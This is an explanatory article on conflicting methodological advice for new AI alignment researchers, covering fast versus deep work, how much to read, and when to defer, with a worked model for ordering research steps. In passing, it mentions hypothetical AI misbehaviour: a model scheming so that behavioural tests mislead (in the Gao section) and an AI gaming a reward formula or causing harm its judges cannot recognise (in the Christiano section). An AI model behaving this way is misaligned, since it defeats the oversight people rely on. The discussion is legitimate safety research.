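# Conflicting advice on how to do alignment research

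## What conflicting advice do new alignment researchers receive?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Newcomers come from mathematics, physics, data science and other fields, and many look for guidance on how to do the work. Experienced researchers have published a lot of conflicting advice. One tells beginners to find out quickly whether an idea fails, while another tells them to stay with the fundamental questions for as long as those take. Researchers also disagree about whether newcomers should turn to the literature or read little and start, and whether they should accept or doubt a senior person's sense of which problems matter.

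### The two branches

Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Ethan Perez (2024) gives examples from his own area, including scalable oversight (finding ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check) and testing whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal workings to explain how it produces its behaviour, is also empirical, but Perez excludes it from the scope of his tips.

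Conceptual alignment research proceeds mainly by argument, definition and mathematics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, recommends an exercise known as the builder/breaker game: think up a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then find the fundamental reason it cannot work, then do the same to another design. Along the way the researcher may have to ask what a concept is, or what goodness is. Other conceptual work is more formal. Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, describes a line of research that looks for mathematical frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of what people can.)

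The branches differ most in their feedback loops, the cycle from having an idea to learning whether it works. Perez wants routine experiments to finish within about 16 hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and have the next one ready by night. He tests some ideas with a single message to a chatbot. A person trying to work out what a concept is has no comparable experiment to run. They rely on their own arguments and other people's objections, and may work for years before discovering that they posed the question badly.

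### A field without a paradigm

Researchers often call alignment preparadigmatic, meaning that people in the field do not yet share problems, methods or standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared framework of a mature science. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the term to alignment generally and to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is to be an agent with goals. Researchers there have not agreed on a set of concepts, theories and methods, though Dovetail thinks they roughly agree on which phenomena need explaining.

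John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quotes Kuhn's example of optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, was fairly free to choose which experiments counted, and ended up writing as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks this describes alignment very well. He believes people lack both the answers and the right way to frame the questions, so finding that frame is a central part of the job.

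The label fits one of the two branches better than the other. Empirical researchers have borrowed many metrics and methods of comparison from ordinary machine learning, so a beginner who trains a model can usually see whether a metric improved. Researchers still disagree about whether such metrics bear on the alignment of much more capable systems. tsvibt doubts that they do, and thinks people who confine themselves to tidy empirical or mathematical questions are choosing problems because they are easy to study. Two competent researchers can therefore agree that an experiment worked but disagree about whether it was alignment research.

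### Why newcomers learn from forums and mentors

Alignment researchers do not agree on what a beginner should know, whereas practitioners of a settled science agree enough that students can learn much of the method from textbooks and laboratory courses. Wentworth writes that nobody currently knows the right combination of background knowledge, and tsvibt denies that anyone could give a newcomer a list of the problems. Ngo recommends a course, the Alignment Fundamentals curriculum, for learning the field's ideas, but to build research skill he recommends mentorship, coding practice and replicating published papers.

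Much of the remaining instruction happens on LessWrong, a discussion site, and the related Alignment Forum. Researchers without a common framework have to explain at length why they chose their problem and tools, and Wentworth says that people built the current LessWrong largely to support that kind of discussion. He also passes on a rough model of successful grant applicants from a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which he considered the best funder for such work in 2021. In that model, a successful applicant usually has an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trust, or visible online writing that shows a grasp of the problem. Wentworth expects most newcomers to rely on their writing. Researchers therefore use the forum to publish and discuss their work and to support their funding applications, and advice on method appears there alongside the research.

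In *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, a participant in Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment researchers, recalls being confused by posts that relied on unstated assumptions about some research agenda. Talking to people, especially at Refine, cleared up much of the confusion. Another newcomer, who wrote *rant on LW culture about how to do research*, got the idea from LessWrong that one should sit down and work out from scratch how to align a superintelligence. After joining a training programme, the newcomer saw alignment researchers relying heavily on earlier work and on experiments.

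Beginners lack research taste, the ability to judge which problems and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Taste is hard to write down, and Neel Nanda (2025) says in *My research process* that it takes a lot of time to develop. Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability and mentors newcomers to it, says that helping people prioritise is one of the main things he adds as a mentor. A beginner who finds a mentor can rely on the mentor's taste while developing their own. Ngo calls the field "mentorship-constrained" and tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, even if that mentor works outside alignment.

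Many newcomers look for a mentor through MATS, a training programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with experienced ones. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. A cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and *Applying to MATS* puts the total since late 2021 at more than 500 researchers. The fellows and mentors in each stream share a research agenda, and methodology varies between streams, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. Two fellows in the same cohort may therefore learn quite different ideas of what good work looks like. To see where the field was investing in new researchers, Pranjal Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the public project lists of MATS and three other programmes,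 SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.

Mentors also write their advice down, often for a handful of people they know. Perez's document describes what he looks for in his own collaborators. Toby Shevlane's *How to succeed as an early-stage researcher* (2021) is a public post adapted from an email meant for first-year research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Readers of a forum post may not have as much in common as those scholars did.

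### The three disagreements

The table gives one adviser and one phrase for each side.

| Disagreement | One side | The other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed or depth | Speed: Nanda, "Fail fast" | Depth: tsvibt, "for however long it takes" |
| Reading or starting | Reading: Wentworth, "read quite a bit" | Starting: Perez, reading papers is "generally not very important" |
| Deference or independence | Deference: Shevlane, "Fit into an established paradigm" | Independence: tsvibt, "defer as little as possible" |

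Deference here means adopting another person's conclusion because of who holds it, without checking the reasons. The opposite is forming an inside view, a person's own worked-out model of a question. Shevlane worked in AI governance, the study of how governments and companies should manage AI, and later added a note that he was unsure how well his views applied to other fields. Perez gives similar but narrower advice within alignment, saying that junior researchers working with someone senior should take that person's guidance on the general direction and explore ideas within it.

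Summarizing this advice in short phrases leaves out its qualifications. Perez makes an exception for the start of a project, when a researcher has to learn what others have already done. Nanda warns that haste can introduce bugs that take up more time than the haste saved. Even tsvibt wants newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned.

Advisers who agree on one row can disagree on another, so the rows do not divide them into quick, deferential experimenters and slow, independent theorists. Perez and tsvibt both discourage heavy reading, but for unrelated reasons. Perez expects to learn more from running an experiment, while tsvibt thinks nobody has yet written down the understanding that a newcomer needs. Wentworth is as keen on independence as tsvibt is, but he wants newcomers to read, partly so that they do not repeat strategies that have already failed.

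### Contradiction and context

Two pieces of advice contradict each other when the same person, in the same situation, cannot follow both. Suppose one doctor tells a patient with a sprained ankle to keep all weight off it for two weeks, and another says to start walking on it tomorrow. The patient has to choose, and one doctor's advice is worse than the other's.

Advice is context-dependent when it differs only because the readers or their problems differ. For example, a doctor may tell a patient with high blood pressure to eat less salt and tell a marathon runner to take extra salt on a hot day. These instructions seem to conflict only if you don't know who each one was for.

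Much of the conflict in alignment advice is at least partly harmless, because the advice is meant for different readers. Wentworth writes that the most common mistake of people entering the field is to have no model of the main obstacles to alignment. A commenter agreed, but only if "entering the field" meant becoming a full-time researcher on a grant, since someone just starting to learn and dabble won't have such a model yet. Perez wrote specifically for people doing highly experimental work on language models, and tsvibt tells readers who mainly want a job that his guide is not for them.

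Readers also tend to make different mistakes. Nanda describes people who get stuck down rabbit holes and need to move on sooner, and others who never start because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity. He tells each reader to use the advice that fits and ignore the rest. A person's background also affects which mistakes they make. A commenter on *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* suggested that people from other disciplines would avoid several of the listed traps but fall into different ones, such as believing that alignment would advance five times faster if everyone understood their old subject, which the commenter admitted to having done.

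Some advice conflicts even when it is meant for the same readers. Ngo and tsvibt both write for junior researchers who want to do conceptual work on the hardest part of alignment, but they recommend different starting points. Ngo writes that thinking mainly about high-level solutions "can't be your plan as a junior researcher". He advises them to work hands-on with models first, and to assume that conceptual work is useless until they have turned it into code or theorems. tsvibt wants them to question the basic assumptions early, because people who put this off can spend years doing research shaped by those assumptions. A researcher could do some of each every week, but would still have to choose one as the main plan for the year.

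People also disagree about which fields a piece of advice applies to. One commenter on Shevlane's post argued that AI governance divides into sub-problems that senior people can hand to juniors, and that this is more typical of fields with a paradigm than of preparadigmatic ones. On that view, Shevlane's advice is sound in AI governance but risky in alignment. Another commenter replied that the advice applied at least to technical AI safety.

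Lawrence Chan cautions in *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research* that much of his advice is aimed at his past self and that "the law of equal and opposite advice applies", meaning that for each piece of advice, some people need to hear the reverse. Advice reversal, the practice of considering the opposite of a piece of advice, follows from this idea, since the people who encounter the advice may be those who need it least.

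### What kind of evidence exists

Nearly everything known about these disagreements is testimony, found in guides by experienced researchers, retrospectives by newcomers, and comment threads where the two groups argue. Some advisers admit they have little evidence for their recommendations. tsvibt describes his as phrased confidently and "without evidence or justification", and lists his credentials as about a decade of work on the problem and some mentoring, with unknown success. Chan wrote most of his posts in about three hours each. Wentworth got his first grant roughly a year after leaving his job. He estimates that a similar person with a clear goal would need a few months, but says this is a guess.

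This kind of testimony is good evidence of what an adviser believes and what happened to them, but weaker evidence of what would happen to someone else. This is partly because of selection effects, where the people who encounter a message differ systematically from those who don't. A similar effect shapes who gives the advice. People who moved fast and did well can write guides recommending it, but those who moved fast and left the field mostly aren't around to object.

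Figures from the training programmes don't settle whether new researchers should hurry or go deep. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is a high share, but MATS chooses its fellows from applicants who already want such careers, and the figure doesn't distinguish fellows who hurried from those who went deep. MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its analysts caution that alumni chose whether to answer, that the engaged and successful were heavily over-represented, and that respondents' views of the programme's effect on them are opinion, "not a controlled estimate".

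A controlled comparison would mean giving two groups of similar newcomers opposite advice and comparing their research a year or two later. Such comparisons are very rare, and none of the advisers in the table offers one as support.

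## Should an alignment researcher move fast or go deep?

The cases for speed and for depth both rest on arguments and on what experienced researchers say worked for them. These arguments conflict less than the slogans suggest, because advice to move fast is mostly about how to test an idea, while advice to go deep is mostly about which ideas deserve the time. The two kinds of advice do conflict when the most important question can't be tested quickly.

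### Information per hour

The case for speed starts from researchers' confusion early in a project. In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing specific hypotheses and writing up the result. During exploration, a researcher often doesn't yet know which questions to ask. Nanda thinks junior researchers get stuck here because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. He tells them to run lots of experiments, plot the data in many ways and keep asking whether they are getting enough information per unit of time.

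Each result shapes the next question, so a researcher can't run all the experiments at once. This is why the length of the feedback loop matters so much. Suppose a problem starts to make sense only after twenty rounds of experiments. That takes about a month if each round takes a working day, but only a day if each takes twenty minutes.

Nanda has several ways to shorten the feedback loop. He debugs code on a small model before running it on the model he cares about, and trains on a little data first to see whether anything happens. He usually does a quick and dirty experiment before one that would take weeks to give a conclusive answer. His advice to fail fast applies the same thinking to whole research directions. A researcher asks how to find out as quickly as possible that a direction is doomed, then looks for the assumption everything else depends on and tests it crudely.

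He also gives newcomers time limits. On practice projects of one to five days, they should change approach after two hours without learning anything, and they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends. On longer projects, he allows about five hours before trying a different approach and two days before seriously considering dropping the problem. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his own team's work, describes a limit of about two weeks. Team members follow their curiosity until then, and afterward look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful.

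The limits for newcomers apply to time spent without learning, not time spent without success. By this standard, an experiment that disproves a favourite hypothesis in an hour has gone well. Someone who drops every problem that hasn't produced a good result within a morning is following a different and probably worse rule.

Besides the risk of bugs, Nanda warns that people who switch constantly without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. He suggests finding the right pace by trial, and points out that some ways of going faster, such as choosing better experiments, don't require any sloppiness. He accepts a close look at a single prompt during exploration, but once a researcher has a hypothesis to test, he wants random samples, strong baselines and a real search for other explanations. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't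 sceptical enough.

He wrote these posts for people in mechanistic interpretability, and hopes they will help in any empirical science with short feedback loops, "and possibly even beyond that". He says short loops are one of the big advantages his field has over the rest of machine learning. A researcher with longer loops can't assume that the time limits apply.

### Too little contact, too little explanation

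Lawrence Chan wrote *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* about a month after ChatGPT's release. He had been meeting newcomers who had read a few papers and were trying to combine the ideas into one ambitious project. He uses "touching reality" to mean getting concrete feedback on an idea. That feedback usually comes from an experiment, but it can also come from a formalism detailed enough to prove new and non-trivial theorems about the idea. Writing code or inventing notation doesn't count by itself.

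Chan gives four reasons to test ideas early. A newcomer's own ideas are probably bad, because the newcomer doesn't yet know the field's main results or its unwritten know-how, and a test shows where the gaps are. Other people's ideas may be bad too, since the results in many machine learning papers don't support the abstract. Even when a paper is honest, its algorithm may not work for someone else, because the paper leaves out an assumption or a detail of the code. Finally, a concrete example makes an idea easier to explain and misunderstandings easier to notice.

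The second and third reasons matter especially for the projects Chan had in mind. Suppose a plan combines four published techniques, each with a 70% chance of working as described. The chance that all four work is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. A newcomer who spends three months on a detailed plan before trying any of the techniques will usually end up with a plan that can't work.

Chan also describes the opposite mistake, which is being unwilling to explain anything. A researcher who makes this mistake trusts only empirical results, even when they make no sense, and has no model of what causes them. They can make progress only by trying small variations more or less blindly, and they end up working on whatever is popular. Chan says that, stereotypically, people from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have too little contact with reality, while academic and industry researchers do too little explanatory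 modelling. He admits making both mistakes.

He wrote about the first because he thought it was far more common among his readers. He later judged the post less necessary as the field moved towards experiments. People who know only the title could easily miss that he also considers the second a danger.

Chan returned to that danger in *Common advice #3: Asking why one more time* (2026). He advises researchers who can explain a result to ask why the explanation holds, exactly one more time than they would by default. For example, someone who finds that the length of a model's written reasoning predicts how easily people can monitor the model would then ask why length would have that effect. Chan usually goes two levels down for a blog post and three for the central ideas of a paper he hopes to build on. Each answer raises several new questions, so a person who never stops asking will never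 finish anything, a problem he calls famously common in his community.

### Which step to do first

For a more exact version of failing fast, Chan refers readers to Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*. Steinhardt recommends starting with the step that has the highest chance of failure per unit of time. He used to do the easy parts of a project first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the plan, along with most of the easy work. The hardest step isn't always the best one to start with either, because a long, tricky calculation may be hard but almost certain to succeed, so doing it first reveals very little.

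The rule is easy to derive for two steps. Suppose a project needs both steps, the researcher can do them in either order, and each one shows whether it has worked only when it is finished. Step A takes *a* days and succeeds with probability *p*. Step B takes *b* days and succeeds with probability *q*, whatever happened in step A. If the first step fails, the researcher stops and never does the second. The expected times are:

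- A first: *a* + *p* × *b*
- B first: *b* + *q* × *a*

Doing A first is quicker when *a* + *pb* < *b* + *qa*. Collecting the terms gives *a*(1 − *q*) < *b*(1 − *p*), and dividing both sides by *ab* gives:

(1 − *p*) / *a* > (1 − *q*) / *b*

When choosing which of two steps to do first, the researcher should divide each step's chance of failure by the time it takes and start with the step that has the larger result.

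Suppose step A takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time, while step B takes 2 days and succeeds 50% of the time. The chance of failure per day is 0.1 / 10 = 0.01 for A and 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 for B, so B should come first.

| Order | If the first step fails | If the first step succeeds | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first | Stop after 10 days (10% of the time) | Both steps take 12 days (90%) | 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days |
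| B first | Stop after 2 days (50% of the time) | Both steps take 12 days (50%) | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days |

The project has the same 45% chance of success in either order, and a successful project always takes 12 days. The order changes only how long the researcher spends on projects that fail. The rule is therefore very useful in research, where most ideas don't work, but would do little for familiar work that rarely fails.

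The rule also works for longer projects. Swapping two neighbouring steps doesn't affect the steps before them or change the chance of reaching the steps after them, so a researcher can sort the whole list from highest failure rate to lowest by comparing two neighbours at a time.

Steinhardt also considers a second model, in which a step can fail at any moment instead of only at the end. The failure rate is then −ln(*p*) / *a*. The two models can disagree when steps have similar failure rates. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task should come first under the first model, but the hard task should narrowly come first under the second. Steinhardt says that both models are probably somewhat wrong, and that in practice nobody can estimate the probabilities very well. It isn't worth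 agonising over the order of steps with similar rates, but the gap between A and B is large enough that their order will stay the same even if the estimates are quite inaccurate.

He expects a further gain from looking for quick ways to learn about a step before trying to complete it. Suppose most of step A's ten days would be spent preparing a dataset, and reading a few thousand raw examples for half a day would reveal almost every case where the data is unsuitable. That half-day has a failure rate of about 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 per day, which is twenty times the rate for the full step and nearly as high as B's. Steinhardt would do B, then the half-day check, and only then the rest of A.

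Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before working this way, and then finished about one project every four months, though he says other changes contributed. One person's experience is weak evidence of how much anyone else would gain. The derivation doesn't depend on his experience, but it does require the researcher to know what the steps are, which is a bigger assumption in conceptual alignment research than in training a model on a dataset.

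### When a quick test misleads

A quick test is worth doing only if a bad idea would probably fail it. Chan recommends trying an insight on a toy example, the smallest case that would show it to be correct. Scott Emmons objected in a comment on the post that he would spend basically no time on toy experiments for a mainly empirical idea, such as an improvement to a neural network's design, because improvements on toy examples often don't scale to real ones. In his experience, lots of papers on reinforcement learning (training by reward) describe methods that don't work. The researchers had tested the method only on toy tasks, or had tested it on harder ones and left out the failures.

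Passing a toy test can be weak evidence that a training method will work at full scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of new methods work at full scale, and that a toy test passes 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Out of 100 methods, 9 good ones and 54 bad ones pass. A method that passes therefore has a 9 in 63 chance of working, or about 14%, up from 10%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. Failing the test is more informative, since it lowers the chance to about 3%.

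Emmons accepts that toy examples help clarify concepts, and he still wants experiments to be simple. He would happily follow Chan's suggestion to prompt an existing language model instead of training a new one, but he wouldn't replace the language model with a tiny or hard-coded one. Chan added a note to the post agreeing that toy results aren't enough by themselves. The two are also partly discussing different uses of toy examples. Chan wants to find out early whether a tool does what its inventors claim, and failure on a trivial case is a reason to doubt it. Emmons is warning people who treat success on a trivial case as evidence about a large one.

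Quick tests can also lead people to drop good ideas. Steinhardt says that someone who tries an approach once and fails may have tested 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. Before ruling out an approach, he wants a solid argument that no version of it can work, and feeling less motivated after a few attempts isn't enough. A commenter in a forum discussion of empirical research doubted that such arguments are available in deep learning, where it may be impossible to falsify an abstract idea. The commenter preferred to try many distinct approaches quickly until one produced an insight that generalised. Both want speed, but Steinhardt wants to understand each failure before moving on, which the commenter thinks is often impossible.

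### The case for depth

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) thinks alignment is probably harder than anything people have ever done. He argues that minds are large and complicated, with aspects that researchers don't yet know how to think about. Someone who avoids those aspects, he says, will end up doing normal science, which he values but doesn't expect to solve alignment fast enough. On this view, researchers need new concepts, and to find them they have to keep returning to fundamental questions. Working through a list of experiments in an efficient order won't produce those concepts.

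He compares people who study only neat empirical or mathematical problems to someone stumbling around under a streetlight. In the old joke, a man looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. A researcher can likewise have excellent feedback loops on a problem whose solution wouldn't make advanced AI any safer.

tsvibt is in a hurry about some things. Besides wanting people to question their basic assumptions early, he wants them to draw a very broad lesson at once when an idea fails. Someone who decides that a chess-playing AI is too simple to teach them much about minds should consider whether the same is true of every system that isn't mind-like. He admits that such sweeping claims are much more likely to be wrong. The researcher's next job is to attack them.

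Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) for a different kind of depth, a complete understanding of how neural networks work. Nanda has come to think that this goal is basically doomed, and prefers projects that use partial understanding to do something useful. Gao gives two reasons for aiming higher. Tests of a model's outward behaviour can fit several explanations, especially if the model might be scheming, and a mechanistic explanation could show which one is right. Future AI will also probably be very different from current models, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

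Unlike tsvibt, Gao argues that deep research can have good feedback loops. In much of this work, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. To test one, they can replace the activity everywhere else in the network with its average value and see whether the behaviour survives. In 2022, one group's circuit for a simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. By late 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gao and colleagues trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier group studied an existing one.

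This is decent evidence that a researcher can pursue a very distant goal and still find out within weeks whether the work is improving, but it is weaker evidence that the work will reach the goal. Gao says that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strongest measures of understanding anyone had devised, so people had to use weaker ones, which Gao expects will prove flawed and need replacing. A researcher could do well on the weaker measures for years without getting much closer to full understanding, which is what tsvibt fears.

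One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible even in principle. To answer a single question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure in the network invalidates the answer, and nobody can hold that much detail in their head. The critic still wanted people to pursue most of the research Gao described. A supporter suggested calling a research agenda promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, even if it looks very limited now. Someone who checks for a useful result every two weeks would probably abandon such an agenda.

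### When no quick test exists

Steinhardt's rule can put a slow task first. A project might depend on a new theory of what it means for an AI to have a goal, which would take 12 months to test and has an 80% chance of failing. The project might also need software that would take 3 months to build and has a 10% chance of failing. The failure rates are about 0.067 per month for the theory and 0.033 for the software, so a researcher following the rule would spend the first year on the theory. If the project stops when either part fails, it takes 12.6 months on average when the researcher starts with the theory and 13.8 when they start with the software.

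The rule also supports tsvibt's complaint about the streetlight effect. People who cite failing fast to justify whatever experiment is easiest have misread Steinhardt. An experiment that would come out the same whether or not the plan is doomed can't reveal that it is. Its failure rate is zero, so it belongs at the end of the list, even if it takes only ten minutes.

But the example assumes the researcher knows that the theory will take 12 months and has an 80% chance of being wrong. In real conceptual work nobody knows this, and after a year the researcher may still not know whether the theory is right. And if they learn that the whole question was confused, they can't just go on to the next step, because the old list of steps no longer makes sense. Steinhardt acknowledges that research goals are often vague, though he doesn't think this changes the principles much. It changes them a good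 deal for someone working on tsvibt's questions, because the most valuable discovery such a person could make is that they had the wrong list, and they can't find that out by reordering it.

Theorists have more quick tests than people tend to assume. In *My most common advice for junior researchers* (2026), Chan recommends trying theoretical claims on small concrete cases. One example concerns why some neural networks generalise better than others. Training a network is like rolling a ball downhill to a low point on a landscape of errors, and one hypothesis is that networks generalise better when they end up in a broad valley. Researchers often measured breadth with the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the ground curves. Chan tests this measure on two simple valleys, *x*² + *y*² and *x*⁴ + *y*⁴. At the bottom of the first, the Hessian has 2s on its diagonal and zeros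 elsewhere. At the bottom of the second, every entry is zero, although the valley clearly has sides. The Hessian therefore fails to describe the second valley's breadth, and anyone who remembers some calculus can work this out in a couple of minutes.

Steinhardt similarly tells theorists to look for counterexamples, and to run a simulation before trying to prove that something is true. These checks only work on claims that someone has already stated precisely, so they don't help a researcher who is still trying to define a concept. For that researcher, finding the precise statement may be most of the work. A sensible version of the speed rule for conceptual researchers is to spend a day looking for a quick test of some part of an idea before committing a year to it. If they don't find one, they know the work will be slow, though it may still be worth doing.

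### Is builder/breaker a fast feedback loop?

In tsvibt's builder/breaker exercise, people design a safe AI and then break the design, which looks a lot like failing fast. He tells people to do it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. They might break five proposals, do something else for a while, then invent and break one or two of their own. He wants beginners to work mainly on complete proposals, because otherwise they won't learn to spot shell games, in which each component looks fine because the hard part is always hidden in another.

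Paul Christiano describes a similar routine in *My research methodology*. He alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. Suppose the first proposal is to write down a formula that rewards an AI for good behaviour. The AI may find a way to score highly without behaving well, so the next proposal is to have people judge its behaviour instead. But the AI may then do harm that the judges can't recognise, and a third proposal has to deal with that. Two people with a whiteboard can get through both rounds in an afternoon.

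So the loop is short, but by Chan's definition it usually doesn't touch reality, since no experiment or proof decides whether the story of failure is right. He quotes Michael Dennis's description of the point where the theory becomes able to correct the researcher. Builder/breaker hasn't reached that point, because the researchers still correct the theory using their own judgement of what is plausible. If they share a blind spot, more rounds won't necessarily expose it.

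A clear story of failure is a good reason to change a proposal, but being unable to think of one is only weak evidence that the proposal is safe, because the researcher may lack imagination. Christiano guesses that there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that "looks like it works", meaning that he and others can't come up with a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. He doesn't equate that with a strategy that does work. The method can also be too strict, since a researcher may reject a proposal that would have been fine in practice because it fails in an exotic situation that will probably never happen. Christiano accepts this because he wants algorithms that have a good chance of working even if nobody knows what future AI will look like.

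Builder/breaker is best understood as a fast loop inside a slow project. Breaking one proposal can take an hour, but seeing what five broken proposals have in common, and finding a concept that explains it, can take years. tsvibt has this slower work in mind when he tells people to dwell. Nanda's advice to move quickly applies fairly well to breaking individual proposals, but he says little about the slower work.

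### How much time is left

The remaining disagreement is about what to spend a year on. In *The shortest path between Scylla and Charybdis*, Thane Ruthenis describes two opposite failure modes: alignment research so concrete that its findings won't generalise to AGI in time, and research so abstract that its findings won't connect to practical reality in time. Most people on both sides could agree with that, but they disagree about which research fails in which way. Faster experiments won't settle this while they also disagree about whether current models resemble the systems they are worried about.

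In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) argues that many people can observe current AI systems in parallel, but that conceptual work is more serial because each step may need the one before it. In the worst case, the field might have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. If Soares is right, hiring a thousand people later won't make up for starting the conceptual work late. That is a reason to start now, but also to doubt that the work will be finished before very capable AI arrives.

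Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that unfinished work can still be useful because people could ask future AI researchers to continue a half-developed research agenda. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Someone replied that short timelines probably make long-term research about ten times less useful, because each hour of deep theory is an hour not spent on the safety of existing systems or on governance. The factor of ten is a guess, and Nesov doesn't offer a number. Much of the value of unfinished work depends on how well an AI could continue a half-finished theory, and on whether anyone could tell if the AI had gone wrong. A newcomer who is optimistic about both can reasonably spend a year on a question they don't expect to answer.

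## How much should a newcomer read before starting research?

A newcomer who has chosen a question, whether for a week or a year, still has to decide how much to read before working on it. The advice conflicts partly because people use the word "reading" for four different activities:

- surveying a field, to find out what other people have tried, what they call it and what they have given up on
- learning a technique from a paper, well enough to use it
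- working through textbooks, to build general background such as linear algebra or probability
- borrowing from other disciplines, such as economics or biology, to find ideas that alignment researchers don't already have

A newcomer can survey a small topic in an afternoon and might need a few days to get a technique working, but textbooks can take years, as they did for the alignment researcher Alex Turner.

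Advisers rarely say which kind of reading they mean. When Wentworth tells people to read quite a bit, he mostly means informal posts in which alignment researchers explain their intuitions, whereas Perez's doubts are about papers. tsvibt advises against searching the alignment literature for the problem to work on. Nanda covers surveys, techniques and textbooks, and puts a time limit on all of them.

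### A month of basics

In his guide to mechanistic interpretability research, last updated in September 2025, Nanda tells newcomers to learn the bare minimum and pick up the rest by doing research.

| Stage | Length | Reading | Research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basics | At most a month, or about 200 working hours | Core maths and techniques, plus a quick survey of the field | Coding exercises and small explorations |
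| Mini-projects | Two to four weeks | Whatever a project turns out to need | Throwaway projects of one to five days each |
| Full projects | Open-ended | Regular literature searches, with close reading of the most relevant papers | Sprints of one to two weeks, with a decision after each to continue or switch |

Nanda doesn't expect newcomers to feel finished when the month ends. He wants breadth before depth, and warns against spending months reading every paper they can find before writing any code, a habit he sees in academic types.

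The month includes only a little textbook material. Newcomers need to be fluent in linear algebra and know some probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus. Nanda tells them not to bother with other areas unless they enjoy maths. They also write from scratch a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models.

He is stricter about techniques, and thinks a newcomer should understand a handful well enough to code each one on a small language model. One is activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect information in that activity, such as whether a statement is true. In a typical exercise, the newcomer collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones and finds the average difference in the model's activity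 between them. Adding that difference back in while the model writes should make the text happier if the newcomer has understood the method.

Nanda recommends surveying the literature by putting very little effort into most papers and a lot into a few. A language model can summarise the ones that only need skimming. The newcomer should read at least one paper in full, summarise it in writing, and be able to explain its motivation and the problem it addresses.

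After the first month, what a newcomer reads depends on their project. Nanda thinks it's fine to stop for half a day to learn background that an experiment needs. He also suggests mini-projects that start from a paper, such as one that found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether the model refuses a request. A newcomer could repeat the experiment on a different model with the same data, which is fairly easy, or look for a direction that controls some other behaviour, which is harder because it needs new data. Either way, they learn the technique and do some research in the same few days.

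Reading becomes more important in the third stage. Someone who wants to publish has to know which ideas others have already worked on, which simple methods a new method has to beat, and what evidence other researchers will ask for. Nanda says this knowledge takes a long time to build and that beginners shouldn't worry about lacking it, as long as they are gaining it.

### Why papers can mislead a beginner

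Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are of little use because their authors weren't sceptical enough, which is another reason to put off close reading. If a newcomer spent a month studying twenty papers, one per working day, Nanda's estimate implies that at least ten of those days would go to papers of little use, and a beginner usually can't tell which ten. The figure is his impression rather than a count. He is sure that at least one paper he himself co-wrote in the past year or two is substantially false.

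The estimate is a better argument against trusting individual papers than against surveying the literature, because later papers often expose mistakes in earlier ones. Nanda gives the example of a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by adding a meaningful direction to the model's internal activity. Follow-up work found that the added direction was so large that it broke the model, and that a random one worked equally well. Someone who studied only the original paper would have learned a false explanation, which an hour spent skimming the papers that cite it might have prevented.

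Newcomers who catch up by reading can also end up on topics that the field has left behind. Nanda often sees people start on research that was popular a year or two earlier, such as studying tiny models trained on arithmetic, which he once did himself but no longer recommends. The old papers still look exciting, and researchers who lose interest in a topic rarely say so in a paper. He doesn't mind this in a throwaway project meant for learning, but on a longer one a beginner needs a recent survey or a mentor to find out which topics have fallen out of favor.

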